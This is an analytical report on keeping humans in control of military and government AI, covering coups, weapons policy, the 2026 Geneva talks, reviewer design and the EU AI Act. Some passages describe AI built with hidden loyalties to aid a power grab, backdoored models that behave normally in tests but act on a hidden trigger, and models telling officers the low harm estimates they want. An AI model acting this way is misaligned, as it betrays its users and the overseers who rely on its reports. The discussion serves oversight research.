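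*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of that work, a government loses a strong reason to keep people content, and citizens lose their means of pressuring it. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry replaces staff to save money. Elections could continue while officials and voters had less and less influence over what the state did.

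*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could commission AI systems loyal to one person. A developer or official could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than its rivals' at planning, persuasion or hacking. In each case, the plotters would need far fewer human accomplices.

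Machines wouldn't have to replace every soldier for an order to succeed despite refusals. Suppose a ruler orders 3,000 troops to clear a square and needs at least 2,000 of them to obey. If 40 per cent refuse, 1,800 remain and the order fails. If obedient machines replace half the troops and 40 per cent of the remaining 1,500 soldiers still refuse, the ruler has 900 soldiers and 1,500 machines, and the order succeeds.

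People usually do obey orders. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and in early June the army went in without him and killed civilians. The men at My Lai mostly obeyed too, and Australian and Dutch officials carried out their schemes for years. Successful refusals are famous partly because they are unusual. But rulers can't be sure in advance which troops will refuse, and that uncertainty may deter them from giving some orders. They would no longer face that uncertainty if they could use machines that reliably obeyed.

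A more hopeful reply is that engineers can build systems to reject unlawful orders, which Davidson and his co-authors recommend along with audits for hidden loyalties. Such systems might even work better than conscience, since fear of a court martial can't influence a program. Robodebt was unlawful, and a program that blocked any debt without proof of fortnightly income would have stopped it on the first day, whatever the minister wanted.

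As with the two keys in Arkin's design, the difficulty is who controls whether the machines refuse. A government that can update the software can remove the restriction from every machine overnight. It can also be unclear during a coup who holds lawful authority. The plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice-president had taken over, and they issued decrees in proper form. A machine designed to obey the lawful president would have needed a way to identify him. Splitting control of updates between, for example, parliament, the courts and the army would make a takeover harder, provided that the plotters did not control all three.

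Refusal can also obstruct legitimate governments. In March 1920 right-wing troops marched into Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. Most of the army's senior commanders refused to fight them, and the ministers fled. The commanders' refusal nearly destroyed the republic, but the putsch failed within days, partly because civil servants refused to work for the new regime and workers held a general strike. Machines built never to fire on their own country's troops would have helped the putsch, as the commanders did.

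A government could respond by automating tax forms while keeping people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as policing protests, making arrests and counting votes. That would be more expensive, and officials would still be able to obstruct an elected minister as well as refuse a dictator's orders.

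## Rules that require human control over the use of force

Keeping people in jobs where they can refuse an order achieves little if they only click "approve". A useful rule has to specify what those people must understand and be able to do. In the debate about weapons, the usual phrase for this is "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced in 2013. The group argued that nobody should accept a machine that attacks without any human control. It included the word "meaningful" because, it said, a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer shows a target, without really understanding the situation, is not in control either.

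Article 36 left much of the definition of "meaningful human control" to later negotiation. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, but it also means two governments can both endorse it and still disagree about almost every weapon.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it is their own and would respond to a good reason to act differently. Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining, and would leave it if it were sunny, has this kind of control, but a sleepwalker doesn't.

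For machines, this becomes two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so a weapon could fly its last hour without a human in the loop and still be under meaningful human control.

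### Applying the conditions to the Harpy

An officer might launch a Harpy, the Israeli weapon that searches an area for radars, to clear a route for aircraft. If the area is open desert and every radar in range belongs to the enemy's air defences, the weapon's behaviour fits the officer's purpose well. It attacks radars that are transmitting, which threaten the aircraft, and has no signal to follow from radars that are switched off, which pose no threat for the moment.

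Now suppose the enemy parks a mobile radar in a school playground. The officer has a strong reason to hold fire, but the signal is the same as before, so the Harpy attacks. The weapon itself has not changed, so whether it meets the tracking condition depends on where and when someone uses it.

The officer can improve matters by limiting the flight. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each hour that a radar within range moves next to civilians, the chance that this happens during a six-hour flight is

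$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26,$$

while for a half-hour flight it is about 2.5 per cent.

Tracing depends on what people know. The officer meets the condition if she knows that the Harpy cannot detect a playground and that the enemy moves its radars, and accepts that she must answer for the result. She doesn't meet it if she has only read in a brochure that the weapon attacks military targets. The engineer who designed the sensor may fully understand its limits but know nothing about this town. Together, the two presumably still don't meet the condition, because it requires one person who knows enough.

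A system with a person in the loop can also fail both conditions. Lavender was Israeli software that marked suspected militants. According to Abraham's sources, some officers checked little more than whether the target was a man before giving approval. If so, their approval depended on almost none of the reasons for sparing someone, and they knew too little about each case to take responsibility for it.

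The tracking condition is weak because it leaves open which reasons are "relevant". A system could follow the reasons of a commander who accepts 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so people who disagree about proportionality will also disagree about whether a weapon meets the condition. No soldier responds to every relevant reason either, and the theory does not define how responsive a system must be. Even so, engineers could test for tracking by changing one fact at a time, as Chupilkin did with forecasts of war, and checking whether the system's choice changes when it should.

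### American, British and NATO wording

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. It added that human judgement can mean involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not have to mean manual control. An officer may therefore have exercised all the judgement the policy requires by the time a Harpy launches.

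The directive requires senior officials to review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. Developers must test weapons realistically and design them to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or otherwise to stop or ask for instructions. This would help with the radar that moves. But the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported after a briefing by Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft experiments on automation bias, was then director of the Pentagon office responsible for the policy.

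The directive's wording may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the latest public version appears to be from January 2023. Yearly reviews make sense for technology that changes this fast, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

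How a weapon is set to operate may matter as much as the wording of the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them "semi-autonomous", the Pentagon directive's term for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. An army could quickly change such a weapon's category without changing its hardware.

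British policy, set out in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. NATO's 2021 AI strategy is broader and looser. It calls for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, reliability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy applies to all AI in defence, so it is one of the few texts here that clearly cover targeting software, but it is a political commitment and doesn't define how much judgement is enough.

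A rule requiring "appropriate" human supervision is easier to defend than campaigners sometimes admit, because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea should not need the same supervision as a drone that searches a town. The problem is that the military that wants to use the weapon also decides how much supervision is appropriate.

### Why targeting software falls outside the directive

The American targeting system Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it is not itself a weapon and a person chooses the target. If similar software is built into a weapon and an operator still selects the target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the special review by senior officials.

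There is a case for excluding software that recommends targets from a weapons policy. Maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts also influence whom an army attacks, and a policy that covered everything an officer reads would be unworkable. The laws of war still apply to the strike, whatever software the staff used. But a ranked list of targets determines much more of the choice than a weather forecast does, and it is uncertain how often supervisors catch errors in such lists.

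The international talks have the same gap, since they concern weapons that act without an operator's intervention. A treaty on those weapons would not have covered the strike on the school at Minab, where people approved the target. It would not have covered Lavender either, if officers approved each attack as the Israeli army's rules require. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect their discussions of autonomous weapons with those on other military uses of AI.

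### The Red Cross proposal

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and proposed two additions.

One proposed rule would ban weapons designed or used so that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers them, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This rule closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The other would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of how an army uses them, and then lose that status. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service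 before the weapon strikes.

A Harpy that attacks military radars in a desert could be lawful under these rules. But the limit on unpredictable effects might forbid the launch if nobody could predict whether those radars would move into a town. A drone that searches a street for men with rifles would be illegal everywhere. Directive 3000.09 would permit both weapons, subject to review and testing.

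The proposal doesn't protect everyone in a target. An autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank and kill its crew, because the weapon's profile describes the tank. The proposal would also disadvantage an army whose enemy fights from pickup trucks, which are civilian objects until fighters use them. That disadvantage is partly intended, since software is likely to confuse a fighter's pickup with a farmer's.

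The ICRC gives practical reasons for the ban on targeting people. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without the risk of killing the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender, and it worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Better sensors might reduce the danger to the wounded, but they could also make the weapons more attractive to an abusive police force. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds, who makes the stronger claim that letting an algorithm decide on life and death is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection, like the argument from dignity, does not depend on how often the weapons make mistakes.

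### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In early September 2026 its expert group agreed on draft elements for an instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, shows general relief at the agreement. The American delegate praised the group's first agreed description of these weapons and its work on human control.

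States had to cut parts of the text to reach this agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An engineer would need something close to these last four properties to show that a weapon meets the tracking and tracing conditions. NATO members had already accepted most of the four in the alliance's own principles, so some governments may object less to the words than to a treaty containing them.

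Small changes of wording also mattered. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, the chair explains that one paragraph now required only that something "can be understood", because actual understanding was difficult to ensure. The tracing condition, however, requires a person who does understand. The chair had also deleted a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties.

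The review conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with this text. Most parties favoured binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the countries that formally proposed negotiations. Britain, Germany and France proposed a compromise that left the legal status open. The United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement.

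Delegates gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), to recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a word that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are right, because the mandate is the first to aim at an instrument, and any state that opposed a treaty in November can block one in 2028.

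Support for binding rules is wide, but less firm than it looks from the UN vote. In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists the five that voted against as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. But voting for a resolution commits a state to little. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties to the convention that had said they were ready to start negotiating, which is still a majority of the 128 parties.

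### Why some states oppose a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel all argue that existing law is enough. The United States makes the most detailed case, in a working paper of 4 November quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and warned that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it. It also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and claimed that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians.

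The argument about speed is a good one. Delegates took three years to agree on non-binding elements, and a treaty built around the AI of 2026 might be obsolete before it entered into force. But a government can also abandon a guideline quickly, and is most likely to want to do so when it is losing a war. The worry about separate regimes applies to every treaty that some states refuse to join. Autonomous functions may protect civilians in some weapons, but the Patriot shootdowns show that they can also kill the wrong people. Neither side has comparative figures for the weapons a treaty would restrict.

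Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its own methods. He saw no convincing argument for preventive bans and said the weapons could have humanitarian advantages. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding research. It also pointed out that countries face different security conditions. This is a real problem, because a state with a hostile neighbour will not want to give up a weapon that the neighbour keeps. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that India and Turkey supported the American preference for guidelines.

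Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus process, as governments frustrated with slow talks on landmines did in the 1990s. The resulting treaty influenced even a state that stayed out of it. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* notes that the United States never ratified it but over time stopped deploying the mines and cut its stockpile. Treaties can also lose members under pressure, and ThePrint mentions recent withdrawals from the landmine ban by European countries that feel threatened by Russia. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines, because their victims would not always be able to tell what had hit them.

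### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed only that people should control the decision to use the weapons.

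The difference matters for a job like Petrov's, which was to inform those who would decide. A state that replaced him with software sending alerts straight to the leadership would arguably break the 2022 promise, but it would not break the narrower one as long as a person gave the final order. That person might have a few minutes and a screen rating the warning's reliability as "highest".

The pledges also leave advice unregulated. A president who picks one of three responses drafted by a language model has controlled the decision in the ordinary sense, even if the model left out the option of waiting. The pledges don't specify how much time or information the person must have, either. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would have made the final choice.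 Their choice would have counted as human control, though they might have known little except that headquarters was silent and that sensors had detected explosions.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. It is unclear whether "automatic" refers to a machine or to standing orders for officers. Outsiders would struggle to find out, or to check any of the pledges, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a software update that removes a human confirmation step.

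### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits by contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions."

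Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own and lacks the judgement of trained troops. But he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, and offered to help research ways to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy.

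Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. They objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. On this view, commanders can't depend on software whose maker might refuse permission during a crisis, and elected governments should decide how to defend a country.

The Pentagon has a strong point about who should decide. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company that sets humane terms this year may have different owners or need the money next year. But "lawful" is a weak limit here, because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon writes the directive that governs them. For example, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced during the dispute, bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department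 policy requires human control. That protection may weaken if the policy changes.

Anthropic's terms restricted fully autonomous weapons but allowed Claude to be used in Maven, where a person approves each target, so they would not have prevented a hurried approval based on a bad record. A supplier's refusal also has little effect if a competitor will sell a similar model without the restriction. Refusal can delay a use, and in this case it made the dispute public.

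Anthropic sued the government, and a case is still pending after a court ruling in August 2026. The lawsuits concern whether the government may punish a supplier in this way. They cannot settle Amodei's question of whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

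Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, so "control" has a wider meaning here than in the weapons talks. A government could keep control of AI development in this sense and still launch a drone that chooses its own targets. The wider meaning could still be useful, because a duty to report incidents might cover targeting software and warning systems that the Geneva talks leave out, if the compact applied to armed forces at all. The United States, Russia, India and Turkey all belong to the G20 and preferred guidelines to binding rules in Geneva, so Burnham will probably find it easier to get them to sign general principles than a duty to let outsiders inspect a weapon.

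## Designing supervision so that a person can change the outcome

A general commitment to human oversight can do harm if the overseer can't do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that give people a role in automated government decisions. Some of these policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official click a button. Others leave the final decision to an official. The most demanding require "meaningful" review, but none defines it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect, and that the policies make bad software look safe enough to adopt.

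Reviewers sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it badly. Police in London who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider such a score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it sometimes does, the defendant relies on the judge to notice when the score is wrong.

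A reviewer may also take the blame for a system they could hardly control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person takes the damage to protect the technology's reputation. One of its cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room did not directly display some of the important water levels, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

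Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. The automatic pumps were responding correctly until the operators overrode them, so the case also supports Green's criticism.

People lower in the hierarchy can be blamed for a system's errors even when its faults are well known. After facial recognition software led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had previously said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

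Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft experiments with West Point cadets, thinks armies can make supervision work because they have unusual control over how they test equipment and train the people who use it. Good design sometimes means that the person watches without intervening. Under the flight manual for the US Navy's F/A-18, the pilot must watch closely during a catapult launch from a carrier but leave the controls to the computer, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

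Green is more pessimistic. Organisations usually buy these systems because the systems predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the systems' mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Still, Green calls it an open question how much supervision could improve with better design, and most of the failures above happened under arrangements that nobody had tested first.

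### What a reviewer can stop

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones lets 40 errors through and blocks 45 sound recommendations. A hurried reviewer who catches only 10 per cent of the wrong ones lets 90 errors through, but both reviewers satisfy a rule that a person must approve every recommendation.

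Carefully reviewing 1,000 decisions at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, while one person spending 20 seconds on each could finish in under six hours. An office that assigns one person to the work for one day is in effect choosing hasty reviews, whatever its policy on human control.

### Judging first and judging twice

One proposal is for the reviewer to judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer. Green cites research in which this improved decisions. In the case of the building with bicycles outside, the officer would study the drone picture before seeing the score of 0.93, and would at least have a chance to use situational judgement.

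This is probably not enough by itself. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments committed to an answer first and still often switched to the robot's. A stricter rule would send every disagreement to someone else instead of letting the reviewer switch. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, correctly judges 80 per cent of the sound recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer will disagree with the machine in 260 of the 1,000 cases, including 80 of the 100 errors. A senior officer could then concentrate on those 260. This fails if the reviewer sees only a file that the software put together, because the picture of the bicycles may not be in it.

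An independent second reviewer checks the recommendations that the first approved. If the second reviewer also catches 60 per cent of the errors they see, 16 of the original 100 remain. The second review takes another 298 hours and blocks about 43 more sound recommendations. A second person may also have a moral intuition that the first did not, or may be calmer, as Arkhipov seems to have been on the submarine.

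But those figures hold only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and they won't be if both rely on the same out-of-date record, as the reviewers of the school at Minab apparently did. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking. It would help to give the second reviewer different sources and not show them the first reviewer's verdict.

### Handing over doubtful cases

A system can act on its high-confidence recommendations and pass the rest to a person. Suppose it passes on the 200 with the lowest confidence, and these include 70 of the 100 errors. The reviewers' 333 hours then allow 100 minutes for each case. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 90 per cent, they stop 63 errors, slightly more than before. If they still block 5 per cent of the sound recommendations they review, they block about 7 instead of 45.

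This uses people's judgement of the situation where the machine's is weakest, provided that the machine can detect where that is. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, warns that a targeting model trained in one environment can give wrong answers with high confidence in another. Maven's image recognition was first trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US military tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, it was of little use until the developers added images of Ukraine.

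In unfamiliar terrain, the 200 doubtful cases might include only 20 of the 100 errors. The reviewers would stop 18, and the other 82 would get through, 80 of them without review. An army should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases. The sample won't catch most of the errors, but it will show whether the machine's confidence still predicts its accuracy.

### Limits on volume, speed, place and target

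Limits on the number and speed of automated decisions give a human reviewer time to use the faculties that the system lacks. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people understand almost nothing of a new situation in under three seconds and learn little more after about seven.

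Five seconds seems far too short for most attacks, because an officer may have to work out who is in a building, whereas a driver has to notice a lorry. ARI itself argues that an operator cannot properly assess and override the machine when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, and it describes its rule only as a minimum. An officer could obey the rule and still approve 1,000 strikes in 84 minutes.

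A cap on the number of cases per reviewer would be stronger, and an army could work within one. At the average pace of the American campaign against Iran, roughly 340 targets a day, fourteen or fifteen people working eight-hour shifts could have given each target a 20-minute check. The opening day would have needed about 42 people. A cap is most likely to fail on a day like that, when a commander waives it. It also can't help where decisions can't be delayed, as in a failing power grid, though decisions in a market can be.

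Where nobody can intervene in time, people can still limit where a machine acts and what it acts against. The half-hour flight for the Harpy is one such limit, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is another. The person who sets the limit exercises situational judgement in advance. ARI proposes that suppliers document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the military buys it. A commander who read that a model was trained on deserts could then keep it out of a city.

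Green suggests a similar division for government. An algorithm may decide mostly by itself if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, while people should decide alone if the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion. Limits set in advance fail when the facts change, for example when someone moves a radar into a playground. Governments also loosen limits under pressure.

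### A right to refuse

A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is wrong, or can't bring themselves to approve it, must be able to refuse without being punished. This lets sympathy and moral intuition affect the decision, even though neither comes with a written argument. Many armies already require soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but that rule wouldn't have covered Scharre's patrol, which by his reading of the law was allowed to shoot the girl with the goats.

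Small details of procedure can undermine the right to override a system. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. These records help an agency spot prejudiced decisions, but tired people will approve the system's recommendation if that takes one click and refusing it takes a page of writing. Asking for a sentence of reasons for either choice would be fairer.

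The record of American judges suggests that giving reviewers unlimited freedom is risky. A safer rule would let an officer veto a strike but not add a target the system had rejected. Such a one-way rule is harder to write for a welfare office or a power grid, where refusing to act can also hurt someone.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This is a good idea if that person can stop the queue and demand more staff. If the person named is the lieutenant at the screen, the army will have created a "moral crumple zone", in which someone takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

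### Testing the person and the machine together

All these arrangements could fail in unexpected ways, so the most important step is to test the people and the system together. Green proposes experiments with ordinary people first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. An agency should adopt the system only if it improves the professionals' decisions and they can supervise it as the agency expects. The agency should also publish its case for the system and get approval through a public process, then keep monitoring, because people's behaviour changes as they use the system.

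A test needs to compare at least people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Without the first two groups, nobody can tell whether the reviewer improves on the machine's decisions or whether the machine makes the reviewer's worse. The cases should include errors that a careful person could find, and the conditions should resemble those in a real headquarters at the end of a long shift.

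Testing can continue after the system is in use. Airports project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An army could plant false recommendations in the same way, with a safeguard to stop anyone acting on them. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and managers could use the scores to blame reviewers instead of giving them more time. Military secrecy makes the public approval Green proposes difficult, though a parliamentary committee could see the results. No test of accuracy can justify a system with an unjust purpose, and Green points out that better reviewers might even make such a system harder to oppose.

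### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used by police forces, welfare offices and employers. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

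- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article gives reviewers a legal basis for the power to refuse, but it does less to ensure that they will know when to use it. Knowing about automation bias does not prevent it, and explanations can increase trust in bad advice as well as good. The article sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires separate checks by two competent people only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. National or EU law can waive even that requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

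In critical infrastructure, Article 14 applies only to AI systems that count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system must meet three conditions to qualify. It must be a "safety component", it must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and its user must be an organisation the government has designated as critical. An ordinary under-frequency relay isn't AI, so the Act doesn't cover it.

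The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow this is. Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, as is software that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about distributing load or shutting down. But a tool that warns the control room of a coming outage is not, partly because a false warning does not itself cut off anyone's supply. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings. If operators come to rely on the tool and it fails to warn them, they may miss an outage that they would once have spotted. The exemption resembles the gap in the weapons rules, where software that only advises a person also gets less scrutiny.

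The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* of its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. This is less reassuring because governments have not agreed on binding rules in Geneva. The Act should still cover a system that an army shares with a police force, at least for police work, because the system's use is not exclusively military. However, Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, notes that national security and public security are hard to tell apart.

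Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, since the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear.

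Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install a safety system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14. The company would also have a reason not to improve the system, because a significant design change would bring it under the law.

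### Training the model to weigh harm

Another approach is to train the model to give civilian harm the weight that a conscientious person would. Unlike a reviewer, the model would apply the same weight to the thousandth recommendation as to the first, and it could do so when nobody had time to intervene.

AI developers already attempt this for general use. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have, and OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. An army could use the same method with a principle such as "look for signs of civilians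 whom the target record does not mention".

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But it also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, because training is imperfect and may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. So even a developer that works hard on moral training does not treat it as a replacement for supervision. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not necessarily those it trains for specialised uses, so an army could not assume that its version had the same values.

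It isn't obvious that a model should weigh harm "as people do", since a model that copied the attitudes American soldiers reported in Iraq in 2006 would copy the bad ones too. A published standard is a better target because outsiders can read it and object to it. But it describes what a developer hopes for, and training can produce something else. The omission bias of some chatbots, for instance, seems to have come from training meant to make them behave well. Better values also can't make up for missing facts, such as the ones that might have saved the school at Minab.

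Good test results would not be enough reason to rely on such training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its users when a hidden trigger appears. Training may also reward something slightly different from what its designers intended. Or a model may give officers the answers they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would count against their plan. That would be especially dangerous because the officers would be basing their judgement on a false figure.

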